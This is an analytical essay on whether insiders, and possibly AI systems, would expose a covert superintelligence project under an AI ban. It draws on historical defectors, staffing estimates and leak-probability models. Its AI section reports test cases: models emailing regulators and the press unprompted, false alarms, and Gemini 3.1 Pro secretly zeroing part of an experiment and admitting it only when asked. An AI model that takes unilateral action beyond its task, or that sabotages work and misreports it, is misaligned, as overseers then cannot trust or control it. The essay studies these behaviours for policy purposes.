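The Soviet biological programme is the clearest evidence that a very large project can stay hidden. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes whose cover was civilian drug and vaccine research. The convention had no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, which some Western scientists found plausible, and the cause remained in dispute for more than ten years.

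Pasechnik directed one of the institutes, in Leningrad. He defected to Britain during a trip to Paris in October 1989 and described a programme much larger and more advanced than Western governments had believed, including work on plague bacteria that could resist antibiotics. Britain and the United States kept this private and pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to explain. In January 1991 the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit four sites. The visitors saw enough to deepen their suspicions, but their hosts had had more than a year to prepare.

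Alibek, the first deputy head of Biopreparat, helped prepare the sites. According to his memoir, he had always believed that the United States had a secret programme too. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American laboratories, found no sign of one, and began to doubt what his government had told him. He resigned and left for the United States in 1992. This is his own account of his motives, written after he had moved to America. If it is accurate, letting a suspected country's scientists inspect the other side's laboratories may make some of them more willing to talk.

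Alibek's account supported Pasechnik's, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued. But Russia never opened its military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the two senior insiders' accounts and Yeltsin's admission were not enough to establish that all the work had stopped.

### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Of the insiders whose names are known, only Kamel gave his evidence directly to international inspectors. He was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had run Iraq's weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles, and set up an inspectorate, UNSCOM, to check that it did. Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995 and spoke to UNSCOM and the IAEA there later that month.

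Kamel was only partly responsible for exposing Iraq's biological weapons, though people often give him the credit. UNSCOM had already found that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria and could not account for it. This led Iraq to admit on 1 July, five weeks before Kamel fled, that it had produced biological agents. After he fled, Iraq also admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them, and its officials took inspectors to a chicken farm where they said he had hidden more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq did much of this before he had met the inspectors, apparently because it feared what he would say. An insider who disappears may therefore be useful even before anyone has interviewed them, if the government confesses to protect itself.

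Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons after the war, but governments believed only the parts of his account that matched their expectations. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons and left out his claim that Iraq had destroyed them. Intelligence agencies also trusted "Curveball", an Iraqi who had made up a story about mobile germ factories. In June 2003 Hans Blix, who led UNSCOM's successor, reported that his inspectors had found no evidence of continuing programmes (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003). American investigators later found no stockpiles either.

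In February 1996 he went home after Saddam promised to pardon him. He was dead within days.

### Why did Iraqi scientists refuse to talk?

Inspectors from UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, entered Iraq in November 2002 with unusually strong powers. Under Security Council Resolution 1441, they could interview anyone they chose, inside or outside Iraq, without an Iraqi official present. They could also help interviewees and their families leave the country. UNMOVIC also had local offices of the kind Rotblat had wanted, first in Baghdad and then in Mosul.

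Blix wanted interviews because, he said in November 2002, a big weapons programme would involve many people, and earlier inspectors had learned a great deal by talking to them. Most of those conversations had gone well, but Iraqi officials had clearly intimidated some of the people interviewed, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. Private interviews were supposed to prevent such intimidation.

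At first nobody would agree to a private interview. By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had asked 16 people and held no private interviews, according to a joint press statement (IAEA, 2003). By the end of February it had asked 28. All 28 refused at first, but three later changed their minds, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that 10 of 38 had accepted, seven of them in the previous week (speech reproduced by Al-Bab). In the end UNMOVIC made 54 requests and held 14 interviews, about a quarter, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

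The late rise seems to reflect a change of government policy more than growing courage. In January Iraq had promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. The first three people to agree, after initially refusing, did so immediately before Blix arrived for more talks in February, and the Iraqi government passed the news to UNMOVIC. If officials could produce volunteers when they needed them, inspectors had reason to distrust acceptances as well as refusals. Blix said that it was hard to rule out undue influence on anyone inside Iraq.

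Many scientists insisted on bringing an official or taping the interview. Blix suggested, in a January statement copied on the Head Heritage forum, that they might want evidence that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. Saddam's officials knew who had met the inspectors, and a scientist who had revealed nothing could not prove it without a witness or a tape. Private interviews were meant to protect the scientists but put them in more danger. In March, an interview with a chemical researcher fell through because he wanted it taped, the fifth since 28 February to fail over a condition like this, according to the IAEA. The IAEA was more flexible in its own nuclear interviews and talked to 17 people. Only two agreed to be interviewed alone and unrecorded, yet the agency found most of the 17 interviews a significant help, as the Iraq Inquiry records.

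Interviewing Iraqi scientists abroad was supposed to let them speak without fear. But Iraq would not let them leave, according to the January news item *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003). Blix had foreseen practical problems before inspections began, and on 7 March he still said he would request such interviews shortly. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 18 March, before any interviews abroad had taken place.

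Even with Iraq's consent, the offer would have been hard to accept. The CIA moved Chang's family in secret, before anyone in Taiwan knew he had anything to reveal. An Iraqi scientist whom the UN had publicly invited to fly out, by contrast, would have come under suspicion at once, and the parents, brothers and cousins who stayed behind would have been within Saddam's reach. Kamel's death had also shown what Saddam might do to someone who talked.

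According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix said in January that a long pattern of refusals would be hard to interpret as anything but intimidation. He was probably right that the scientists were being intimidated, but Iraq had no active weapons programmes for them to reveal. People who fear their government will refuse whether or not they have a secret, so an inspectorate can't treat their refusal as evidence of a violation.

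The refusals did real damage, though, because the scientists might have helped to clear Iraq. A government that terrifies its scientists loses them as witnesses, even if it is innocent. Iraq claimed to have destroyed its anthrax in 1991 but had few documents to prove it, so the people who had done the work were the best witnesses. Iraq named some of them only in the last weeks, and the inspectors left before interviewing them. Blix said afterwards that such interviews might have helped, but that the regime put the credibility of all of them in doubt.

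### Who revealed Natanz?

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. It credited its own network of sources inside the country. Analysts in Washington published satellite pictures that December and concluded that Natanz was a plant for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors went there in February 2003 and saw centrifuges.

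The group's account of its sources may not be true. Some journalists and former officials have said that Israeli intelligence gave the group the information so that the announcement would seem to come from Iranians. Others have said that American intelligence already knew about the site. Nobody has settled the matter in public, and it may be that no insider chose to report anything, so Natanz isn't good evidence that insiders will report secret programmes.

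The case shows that inspectors may be able to use a report without knowing its source. The group had named a location, and anyone with a satellite image of it could check for a large construction site. Checking would have been much harder if the report had been about a few racks of chips in an office building.

### The Manhattan Project

The American wartime project to build the atomic bomb employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. The public found out what the workers had been making on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Newspapers had printed a few hints, and security officers had investigated more than a thousand cases of loose talk, but nobody had given the public a clear account of the project. Most workers could not have done so, because their employers had told them only what they needed to know for their own jobs.

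The United States failed to keep the atomic bomb secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, volunteered to help Soviet intelligence in 1941 and later passed on the design of the plutonium bomb while working at the Los Alamos laboratory. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, approached the Soviets independently when he was 19. Both acted mainly out of political conviction. Stalin already knew about the bomb when Truman hinted at it in July 1945, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely copied the American one.

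Rotblat was at Los Alamos too. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left at the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up. By his own later account, he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He would later call for a universal duty to report, but although he understood the project and objected to it, he said nothing in public until the war was over. He had no treaty to invoke and no international body to tell.

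The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how staff would behave under a ban, because its workers were helping their country in a war and were not violating any agreement. Its spies are more instructive. Fuchs and Hall found someone to tell because the Soviet Union wanted what they knew and had people ready to receive it. An inspectorate would have to be as easy for insiders to reach.

### The cases nobody knows about

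These cases can't show how often insiders expose secret programmes, because the list leaves out any programme that nobody exposed. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Foreign governments strongly suspected that it had a weapons programme, but the public didn't learn of the weapons until President F. W. de Klerk announced it in 1993. If he had kept quiet, the programme might still be a rumour. Other governments may have started smaller projects and closed them without telling anyone.

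The list is also biased in the other direction, because intelligence services keep their informants secret. The public would probably know much less about Chang if he had not had to flee. Some programmes may have ended after a private warning that drew on a source nobody has ever named. The list also omits insiders who tried to report but failed because the authorities caught them first or the recipient didn't believe them.

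Most of the insiders who succeeded were senior. Pasechnik ran an institute, Chang and Alibek were deputies near the top, and Kamel was a minister. They knew how the parts of their programmes fitted together, which a technician or supplier usually would not, and listeners had reason to take them seriously. Vanunu was the exception, and he needed photographs to be believed. A covert AI project might have only a handful of people with this overview, and its leaders would choose them carefully.

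Vanunu, Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel, four of the six named insiders, were also already abroad when they first told anyone. Chang reported while still in his job, but the CIA had recruited him while he was visiting the United States. Only Mirzayanov began at home, in the last months of the Soviet Union, when the press had become unusually free. A government that wanted to keep an AI project secret could learn from this and stop its senior researchers from travelling.

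## How many people would know about a secret superintelligence project?

The best guide to the likely size of a covert AI project is the number of people who build AI models openly, because nobody has published a covert project's staff list. Companies often credit contributors by name in the paper that describes a model. Baker and colleagues counted these names for three models from 2023 and 2024, and Scher and colleagues did the same for six models, most of them newer.

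| Model | Company | Year | People credited | Of whom "core" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 287 | 85 |
| Gemini | Google | 2023 | 1,254 | 712 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 2024 | 1,135 | Not counted |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 2024 | 529 or 559 | 222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2024 | 199 | Not counted |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 2025 | 177 | Not counted |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 2025 | 168 | Not counted |
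| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2025 | 470 | Not counted |

These figures are hard to compare because each company decides whom to credit. OpenAI listed 30 per cent of the people credited on GPT-4 as core contributors, while Google listed 57 per cent of those on Gemini as core. The difference probably reflects the companies' customs more than how they divide the work. Even a single list is hard to count, since the two counts for Llama 3 differ by 30 names.

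The lists also leave out many potential witnesses. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's cloud division for helping to design and manage the computers behind GPT-4, but apparently named none of the division's staff. The lists also usually omit people who build and maintain data centres, suppliers' employees, and the staff who turn a model into a product.

A covert project would have no customers, so it could manage without some of the people on these lists, such as those who polish the model for the public or defend it in the press. The three Chinese lists from 2025 and late 2024 suggest that fewer than 200 credited people can build a strong model, and a government planning a covert project would probably start from a figure like that rather than from Google's. But those teams could recruit openly and discuss their problems with outsiders. A covert team would also need people to guard the site and maintain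 its cover story. Building superintelligence, which nobody has done before, could also take more people than building another model of a familiar kind.

### How many people have the skills?

Scher and colleagues also estimated how many people in the world could contribute to such a project, putting the number critical to frontier AI development in the hundreds. Their evidence is thin. It includes a 2025 interview in which David Luan, who headed an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge amount of computing power.

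They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 names on six lists, then nearly doubled that number to allow for companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, that reveal too little about their teams for their staff to be counted. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. The main chip companies employ around a million people, though perhaps only a few thousand are crucial researchers, and millions more people have basic technical knowledge of AI.

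The right figure for the number of qualified researchers depends on how much skill a covert project needs, and it affects how easily inspectors could notice missing people. Suppose the project recruits 150 researchers. If only 500 people in the world are good enough, it has taken nearly a third of them, and their colleagues will wonder where they went. If 5,000 are good enough, it has taken 3 per cent, which is probably fewer than change jobs in a normal year. Rotblat's idea of a register of scientists would work much better in the first case.

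One researcher at MIRI estimates that if the top 500 researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate. The researcher calls this a gut estimate, and there is no agreed list of the 500. If it is right, keeping track of these people would be very worthwhile but not enough, because advances that would have taken two years would still arrive in six, and some people outside the 500 would become leading experts over the next few years.

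Inspectors can also miss a project that recruits nobody. A company that already employs 200 suitable people could move them to covert work without changing their job titles or workplace. To address this, the MIRI draft suggests that the United States and China place auditors in high-risk organisations, including former AI research companies, and monitor the jobs of people who used to do restricted research. The auditors would see whether a company's staff were doing the work it claimed. They would be less useful against a government laboratory they didn't know about.

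Some specialist groups are much smaller. If a treaty relied on security features inside chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, a violator who wanted to defeat these by attacking the hardware would probably need hardware security researchers. An academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students, and that only a handful of groups are very good at attacking hardware. Another estimated that Europe has at least 200. The best American groups know each other, so an inspectorate could plausibly contact most of the leading people and tell them how to report anyone who seeks their help with a violation.

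### Who would see each kind of violation?

The number of witnesses also depends on how the violator cheats. Baker and colleagues list people who would have information about three kinds of violation. In a false declaration, a company or state declares a project to the inspectorate but lies about it, for example by reporting safety tests that never took place. In an undeclared run, it does unreported work on chips that inspectors already monitor. With a hidden data centre, it conceals both the chips and the work.

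| People who could know | False declaration | Undeclared run on known chips | Hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and engineers on the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials and executives who order or coordinate it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists who defeat the monitoring, if there is any | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff of a lawful project altered to provide cover | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
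| Data-centre managers and operators | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Builders, cluster designers, and suppliers of chips and power | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Finance, procurement and legal staff | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

"Not listed" doesn't mean that such people could never find out, since an accountant might hear about a false declaration in conversation. But the pattern is useful to an inspectorate, because the violation with the most witnesses is the one that its instruments are least likely to detect. That violation is a hidden data centre, which has no inspectors or sensors in it but can't be built without electricians, chip dealers and somebody to pay the bills. A false declaration may involve only the people who did the work and the managers who lied about it, but inspectors can examine the chips it concerns.

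Trying to hide a project can also add witnesses. A state could build a data centre under water to keep it out of satellite images, but few companies have ever built one there, and their staff would know about the contract. It could also try to tamper with a chip's design before production, but someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally learn of such a change, because it needs several layers of approval and the company tests the chips for anomalies.

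However, Baker and colleagues considered projects that use thousands of chips for months. A project that fits in a shipping container would involve far fewer people in every row of the table.

Their list also doesn't cover restricted research that breaks no rule about chips. A few people could test new training methods on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep, and no builder or supplier would have anything to report, because the hardware would be legal. The witnesses would be the researchers and whoever was paying them. Baker's table is therefore reassuring about big projects, but it is of little use for judging small ones, which would be the hardest to detect under a ban.

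### Working on a project without understanding it

Many people working on a covert project may not know what it is for. Its managers could compartmentalise the work, as those of the Manhattan Project did, so that each person knows only what their job requires. Managers might tell electricians that they are wiring a data centre for a bank, tell the people preparing training data that it is for a translation service, and ask programmers to speed up a calculation without saying what it is for. All of these jobs exist in lawful businesses, and the MIRI draft would still allow AI research for specific purposes such as drug discovery, so a plausible cover story would be easy to find.

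Consider a hypothetical project with 200 staff. Sixty build and run the site, and could tell an inspector that it contains AI chips. A hundred write software or prepare data, and know that someone is training a model but not how big it is. Thirty see the results of the main training run and could work out that it exceeds the legal limit. Only the remaining ten know that the project is deliberately hiding from the inspectorate. The leaders would have to vet 40 people very carefully and could treat the other 160 much like ordinary contractors. If one of the 160 became suspicious, they could give the inspectorate an address and a description of their own work, but couldn't prove a violation.

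These numbers are invented, and real AI research may be harder to divide up. Researchers improve a model by seeing how it performs and deciding what to change, so a project that shows the results to only a few people will probably make slower progress. A leader in a hurry might therefore share them more widely. Compartmentalisation should slow the project less once the researchers have settled on a method and mainly need to run it on more chips, and by then there may be little time left for anyone to report the project.

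A ban defined only by capability would make compartmentalisation more effective, because staff who could count the chips would have no limit to compare the number with. The testing team might be the only people who knew how close the model was to breaking the rules.

Baker and colleagues suggest a partial solution: ask employees to check facts instead of asking whether they have seen a violation. Inspectors would show employees the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their work and ask whether they were correct. An engineer who suspected nothing could then report that her training job used twice as many chips as her employer declared.

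Employers would worry that inspectors might see their secrets, and inspectors would worry that employers might intimidate the engineer. Baker and colleagues propose putting the declaration on a computer in a room where a representative of each side can watch the engineer but neither can see her screen or keyboard. This lets the inspector confirm that she looked at the declaration while assuring the employer that the inspector did not see it.

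This should work well for false declarations and for unreported work in known data centres. A hidden data centre has no declaration to correct, so inspectors might instead show an electrician a list of declared sites in the region and ask whether they had worked on any others. But inspectors would first have to know which electricians are worth asking. A company like TSMC or Amazon's cloud business has around 100,000 employees, far too many to interview regularly. Baker and colleagues also accept that the method fails if every accomplice is loyal enough to lie.

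### Does automation remove the witnesses?

AI systems can do a growing share of the programming and experiments in AI research, so a future project might need far fewer researchers. Suppose the imaginary project had 130 researchers and programmers among its 200 staff, and AI systems took over nine-tenths of their work. If the leaders dismissed everyone they no longer needed, 13 of the 130 would remain, and the total staff would fall from 200 to 83. Most of those 83 would work on the building, its security or its accounts. They could still report that the site existed, but the project would have lost most of the people who could explain what it was doing.

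Companies' figures on automation are a poor guide to how far AI has replaced engineers. Scher and colleagues note that some big technology companies claim AI writes a substantial fraction of their code, but the same number of engineers may still be deciding what it should write and checking the results. Ordinary companies have good reason to keep their engineers and get more done. A covert project would have an extra reason to let them go, because shrinking the team before the secret work starts leaves fewer people who could reveal it.

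Baker and colleagues expect automation to make personnel-based verification less effective, but they think a project would still need some people even if AI systems could do all the engineering. People would have to lead the organisation and to build and maintain the data centre. They might also supervise the AI systems, especially if the project's leaders were afraid of losing control of them. Running thousands of AI systems as researchers takes chips and electricity, so a project that replaced people with software might need a larger site, with more builders and suppliers.

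The employees who remain may also understand less. *AIs as Whistleblowers* points out that employees of AI companies could lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice misconduct. A manager who reads a weekly summary of what the AI systems have done may miss something a programmer would have noticed in the code. This has a similar effect to compartmentalisation, even if nobody planned it.

A small team might not even need its own AI researchers. The MIRI draft would let companies continue to run existing AI models in monitored facilities, and a covert team could try to use one of these services for restricted research. Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is training a new AI system is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous research. In August 2025 they judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable of doing much of this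 research. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the inspectorate would have to plan for ones that can. Because only two or three people might be able to report such a project, the inspectorate would need to find out what people were asking lawful AI services to do.

### Could the AI system report the project?

If AI systems replace the researchers, they will see much of what the researchers would have seen. Baker and colleagues briefly suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues more fully for a similar approach inside AI companies. It proposes having AI systems report misconduct they come across while doing other jobs, rather than building special systems to look for it.

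In the essay's main example, an AI system working on a company's training software opens a file listing who has access to what and finds that an outside account can read unreleased models. It then discovers that the person who gave it the task granted this access and switched off the alarms. It sends the evidence to the company's internal reporting channel without telling that person. A human engineer might have hesitated for weeks out of worry for their career, but an AI system has no job or family that anyone could threaten.

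Some AI models have already done this in tests, though their developers did not intend it. The AI company Anthropic described one case in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. The company's researchers placed the model in a simulated drug company and told it to act boldly and follow its conscience, even against routine procedures. When a simulated user asked it a loosely related question, it found files showing that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects in a drug trial. Before the user could intervene, it emailed a summary to the American drug regulator and a government fraud hotline, and copied the financial regulator and a news organisation.

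The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench, which gives models evidence of wrongdoing and various tools, and records whether they contact the authorities or the media. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, thought it showed that the behaviour was less specific to Claude than people had assumed. Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds* reports that in Browne's tests, xAI's Grok 4 contacted the government in every run and the media in 80 per cent of them. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's smaller Grok 3 mini were among the least likely to report. Two models from the same company could therefore behave in opposite ways, and an inspectorate couldn't assume that an unfamiliar model would report anything.

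These rates depend heavily on how the tests are set up. *What can be learned from scary demos?*, a write-up of a hackathon project, examined a version of the test in which the model keeps a company's logs and can also use a command line connected to the internet. The reporting disappeared after small changes such as merging the logging tool into the command line and removing a sentence that told the model to decide for itself when and how to use its tools. The experiment was quick and rough. It identified reports by searching for a single command and stopped each conversation after four turns, so it may have missed as many as half of the reports, though the author thought this did not affect the overall pattern. When asked about the test prompts, all of the models also said that they were looking at a test.

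### False alarms

The most careful of these experiments is a case study in Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced a tool that uses AI models to test other AI models. Each tested model worked in a fictional organisation on a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. The researchers buried the evidence of wrongdoing deep in a large set of files. They gave these models ordinary goals, such as protecting shareholders' interests, and avoided instructions to act boldly.

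Models that worked independently, with a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, were much more likely to report it than models acting as someone's assistant, which usually told only the user what they had found. When the organisation's leaders seemed innocent, the models tended to report the wrongdoing to someone inside the organisation. They contacted outside authorities only when the leaders were clearly implicated, which is roughly what we would want from a human employee. The leaders of a state-run covert project would be implicated by definition, so a model that behaved this way would at least try to contact someone outside.

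But the models also reported organisations that had done nothing wrong. In one scenario, a company was releasing clean water into the ocean. The files said explicitly that this was safe, but they also contained messages about keeping it quiet. Some models still tried to report it, though less often than they reported real wrongdoing. In another scenario, the supposed offence was putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic concluded that the models were responding partly to a story pattern in which a secret memo leads to a brave disclosure. A ban on superintelligence would create many innocent situations that fit this pattern, because lawful AI companies would still have trade secrets and military data centres would still be confidential.

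Even a low error rate could produce too many false reports to investigate. Suppose AI systems around the world checked a million pieces of lawful work a day and wrongly reported one in 100,000. The inspectorate would receive ten false reports a day, or 3,650 a year. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. Officials would have to dismiss nearly all of the reports without a visit, and they might dismiss a genuine report from a person too.

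*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that developers could reduce mistakes by training models for whistleblowing, which nobody has seriously tried. In its example, a model notices that someone has removed three safety tests. A well-trained model would check the records, find that two senior engineers had approved the change and that better tests had replaced the old ones, and report nothing. An inspectorate's reporter would need similar judgement about restricted research, where even the people drafting the rules are unsure of the boundaries.

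To catch a dishonest user, a model trained this way would sometimes have to collect evidence where the user can't see it, and perhaps hide its reasoning as well. The essay accepts that hiding either could make it easier for an AI system to scheme against people, and recommends letting separate monitors see everything. Governments that write a treaty because they fear losing control of AI would have to be especially careful about teaching AI systems to work behind their users' backs. The essay also quotes a later system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic still called whistleblowing unintended and advised against giving its models powerful tools in situations that might provoke it.

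Models may also respond to wrongdoing in ways that don't help an inspectorate. In an experiment from *Why did my model do that?*, a model had to improve an email asking investors for money. The company's files showed that its main client used its product to watch and target a population. The model sometimes added its concerns to the email, sometimes refused to continue, and sometimes improved the email without raising any concerns. In a simulated AI laboratory described by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros, let the experiment appear to succeed, and admitted this only when asked directly. Secret sabotage might slow a covert project, but the inspectorate would still not know the project existed.

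It is also unclear who would be liable if an AI system that reports on a whistleblower's behalf wrongly revealed confidential information. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) says the law still needs to settle this, and asks whether the European Union's whistleblower protections cover people who set up such systems. An engineer who could be sued over every false alarm would have little reason to set one up.

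### Could a violator remove the behaviour?

A violator could train its AI systems not to report, or never train them to report. Baker and colleagues reply that people would have to do this, and that those people could become whistleblowers. An engineer ordered to stop the company's AI systems from reporting treaty violations would understand at once that the company was planning one. Compartmentalisation would help little, because it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for the order.

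The reply is weaker if removing the behaviour takes little work. In the hackathon experiment, small changes to the tools and instructions were enough, and one person could make changes like these without explaining them to anyone. Training can probably make the behaviour more robust, but a covert project can simply run its AI systems on computers with no connection to the outside world, where they would have no way to send a report. Secret laboratories often isolate their computers anyway, so an instruction to do so would not reveal anything to the staff.

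AI models that report violations would be more useful where the violator doesn't control the whole system. A company that rents a model from another company can't retrain it freely or cut it off from its provider. If the company's staff used the model for restricted research, the model could alert the provider, which could pass the report to the inspectorate. This would make it harder for small teams to use lawful AI services in place of human colleagues. A government that trained its own models could have one or two engineers, whose loyalty it had already tested, train them not to report.

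## How does the number of insiders affect the chance of a report?

A bigger team is more likely to include someone who reports it, but how much more likely depends on how often each person would speak. The simplest model gives every insider the same probability, p, of making a usable report in any one year. This is the report rate. An insider stays silent for a year with probability 1 − p. If nobody's decision affects anyone else's, the chance that N insiders all stay silent for T years is 1 − p multiplied by itself N × T times. The chance of at least one report is whatever remains:

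P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that p is 0.1 per cent, so that about one insider in a thousand reports each year. Over two years, the chance of a report is about 10 per cent with 50 insiders, 63 per cent with 500 and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

N and T appear in the formula only as a product, so the risk of a report depends on the number of person-years. If a team of 50 needs six years instead of two, it accumulates 300 person-years instead of 100, and the risk rises from 10 to 26 per cent. At this rate, the risk reaches 50 per cent at about 700 person-years, such as 350 people working for two years or 70 people working for ten.

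A report also has to arrive early enough for the inspectorate to act before the project finishes. If the inspectorate needs six months, only reports made in the first 18 months of a two-year project are in time, and with 500 insiders the chance of such a report is 53 per cent, down from 63 per cent over the full two years.

### Estimating the rate from exposed secrets

The best-known attempt to put a number on p comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax as big as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. He treated leaks, whether deliberate or accidental, as random events with a steady average rate:

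L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the chance of at least one leak within t years, and φ is the chance that at least one of N people leaks in a given year. Grimes uses φ as the average number of leaks per year. For a few hundred people, his formula gives nearly the same answers as the simpler one. For huge groups it gives lower answers, because φ can never exceed one leak a year, so the risk takes at least three years to reach 95 per cent however many people know. For a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965, Grimes's figure is 3.7 years, while the simpler formula gives 1.8 years at the same rate.

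Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each secret's chance of exposure had reached at least 50 per cent by the time it came out, and calculated the rate from that.

| Secret | People counted | Years hidden | Estimated rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance, exposed by Edward Snowden | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
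| The Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, exposed by Peter Buxtun | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| Unsound forensic science at the FBI, exposed by Frederic Whitehurst | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Over two years, 500 insiders would have a 0.4 per cent chance of producing a report at the lowest of these rates and a 22 per cent chance at the highest. Grimes calculated that, at the lowest rate, about 500 people could keep a secret for 25 years before the risk of exposure reached 5 per cent. The illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent is four times his highest estimate, so the 63 per cent chance it gives for 500 insiders looks optimistic.

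Grimes made his rates low on purpose. He was arguing against conspiracy theories, so he chose assumptions that favored the imagined conspirators. For example, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who could have revealed PRISM. If only 300 of them knew about it, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher.

### What the critics found

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes the most thorough case against the estimate. Like the list of exposed weapons programmes, Grimes's sample leaves out every secret that nobody revealed. Hagen also objects to the headcounts, because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its staff could discover a secret inside it. He cites the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who points out that people can take part in a conspiracy without realising it.

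Counting people who knew nothing makes the estimate of p too low, while ignoring secrets that survived makes it too high. Grimes thought the overcounting probably had the larger effect, but he had no way to measure the bias from his choice of cases.

The rate of reporting estimated from the FBI case depends heavily on which people are counted and from what year. Grimes started in 1992, when Whitehurst began writing hundreds of letters to his superiors. Starting in 1932, when the laboratory opened, would cut the rate to about 1 in 47,000 per insider per year. Keeping the 1992 start but counting only the 28 agents who did the disputed hair analysis would raise it to about 1 in 230. For 500 insiders over two years, the lower rate gives a 2 per cent chance of a report and the higher rate gives 99 per cent, so a single case can support almost any conclusion about whether a covert AI project would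 be reported.

Dentith also objects that the people who exposed the three secrets were not conspirators. Whitehurst, for example, revealed misconduct he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that they still worked inside the institutions involved. This is encouraging for an inspectorate, because colleagues who come across a project without joining it could also be witnesses.

Hagen's more important objection is to Grimes's assumption that any leak would end the conspiracy. Several people had spoken about the agency's surveillance before Snowden. Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged in 2006 that it was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. Two of the agency's own employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward, with little effect, before Snowden provided proof. Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded, and a group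 that included another health official, Bill Jenkins, sent an editorial about it to two national newspapers, which did nothing. Grimes's rates therefore measure successful exposures, which are less common than attempts to speak up. An inspectorate that took early reports seriously could achieve a higher rate from the same number of insiders.

Readers found a separate mistake in the mathematics within days of publication. Grimes had modelled groups that shrink as members die or leave, and for these groups his formula made the chance that a secret had already been exposed fall over time. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients springing back to life. In the same discussion, Martin Robbins objected that one of the three rates was over 50 times larger than the others, so they could not yield a general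 value. The paper's editor answered that three estimates were better than none.

In a *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced tφ with the sum of the risk over the whole period, which can only grow. His results for groups of constant size did not change. The correction matters for a covert project that dismisses staff once AI systems can do their work. Cutting the team from 500 to 100 slows the growth of the risk but doesn't reduce the risk already accumulated, and the 400 who left still know what they saw. Grimes also suggested that removing members quickly could cause panic and disunity, making each remaining person more likely to talk.

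### When everyone stays silent together

All these figures assume that insiders decide independently. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, his 2021 follow-up, Grimes calls the process "memoryless", meaning that the chance of a leak next year does not depend on the past. But people on a covert project share the same bosses, guards and fears, so anything that silences one of them may silence all of them.

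Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a project's screening or threats are good enough to keep everyone quiet, and a 60 per cent chance that insiders behave as in the simple model. The chance of a report becomes

P(at least one report) = 0.6 × (1 − (1 − p)^(NT))

At the illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance of a report within two years falls to 6 per cent for 50 insiders and 38 per cent for 500. It is just under 60 per cent for 5,000 insiders and cannot exceed 60 per cent even with a million. Once a project is large, an inspectorate gains much more from reducing the chance that everyone stays silent than from finding more potential witnesses.

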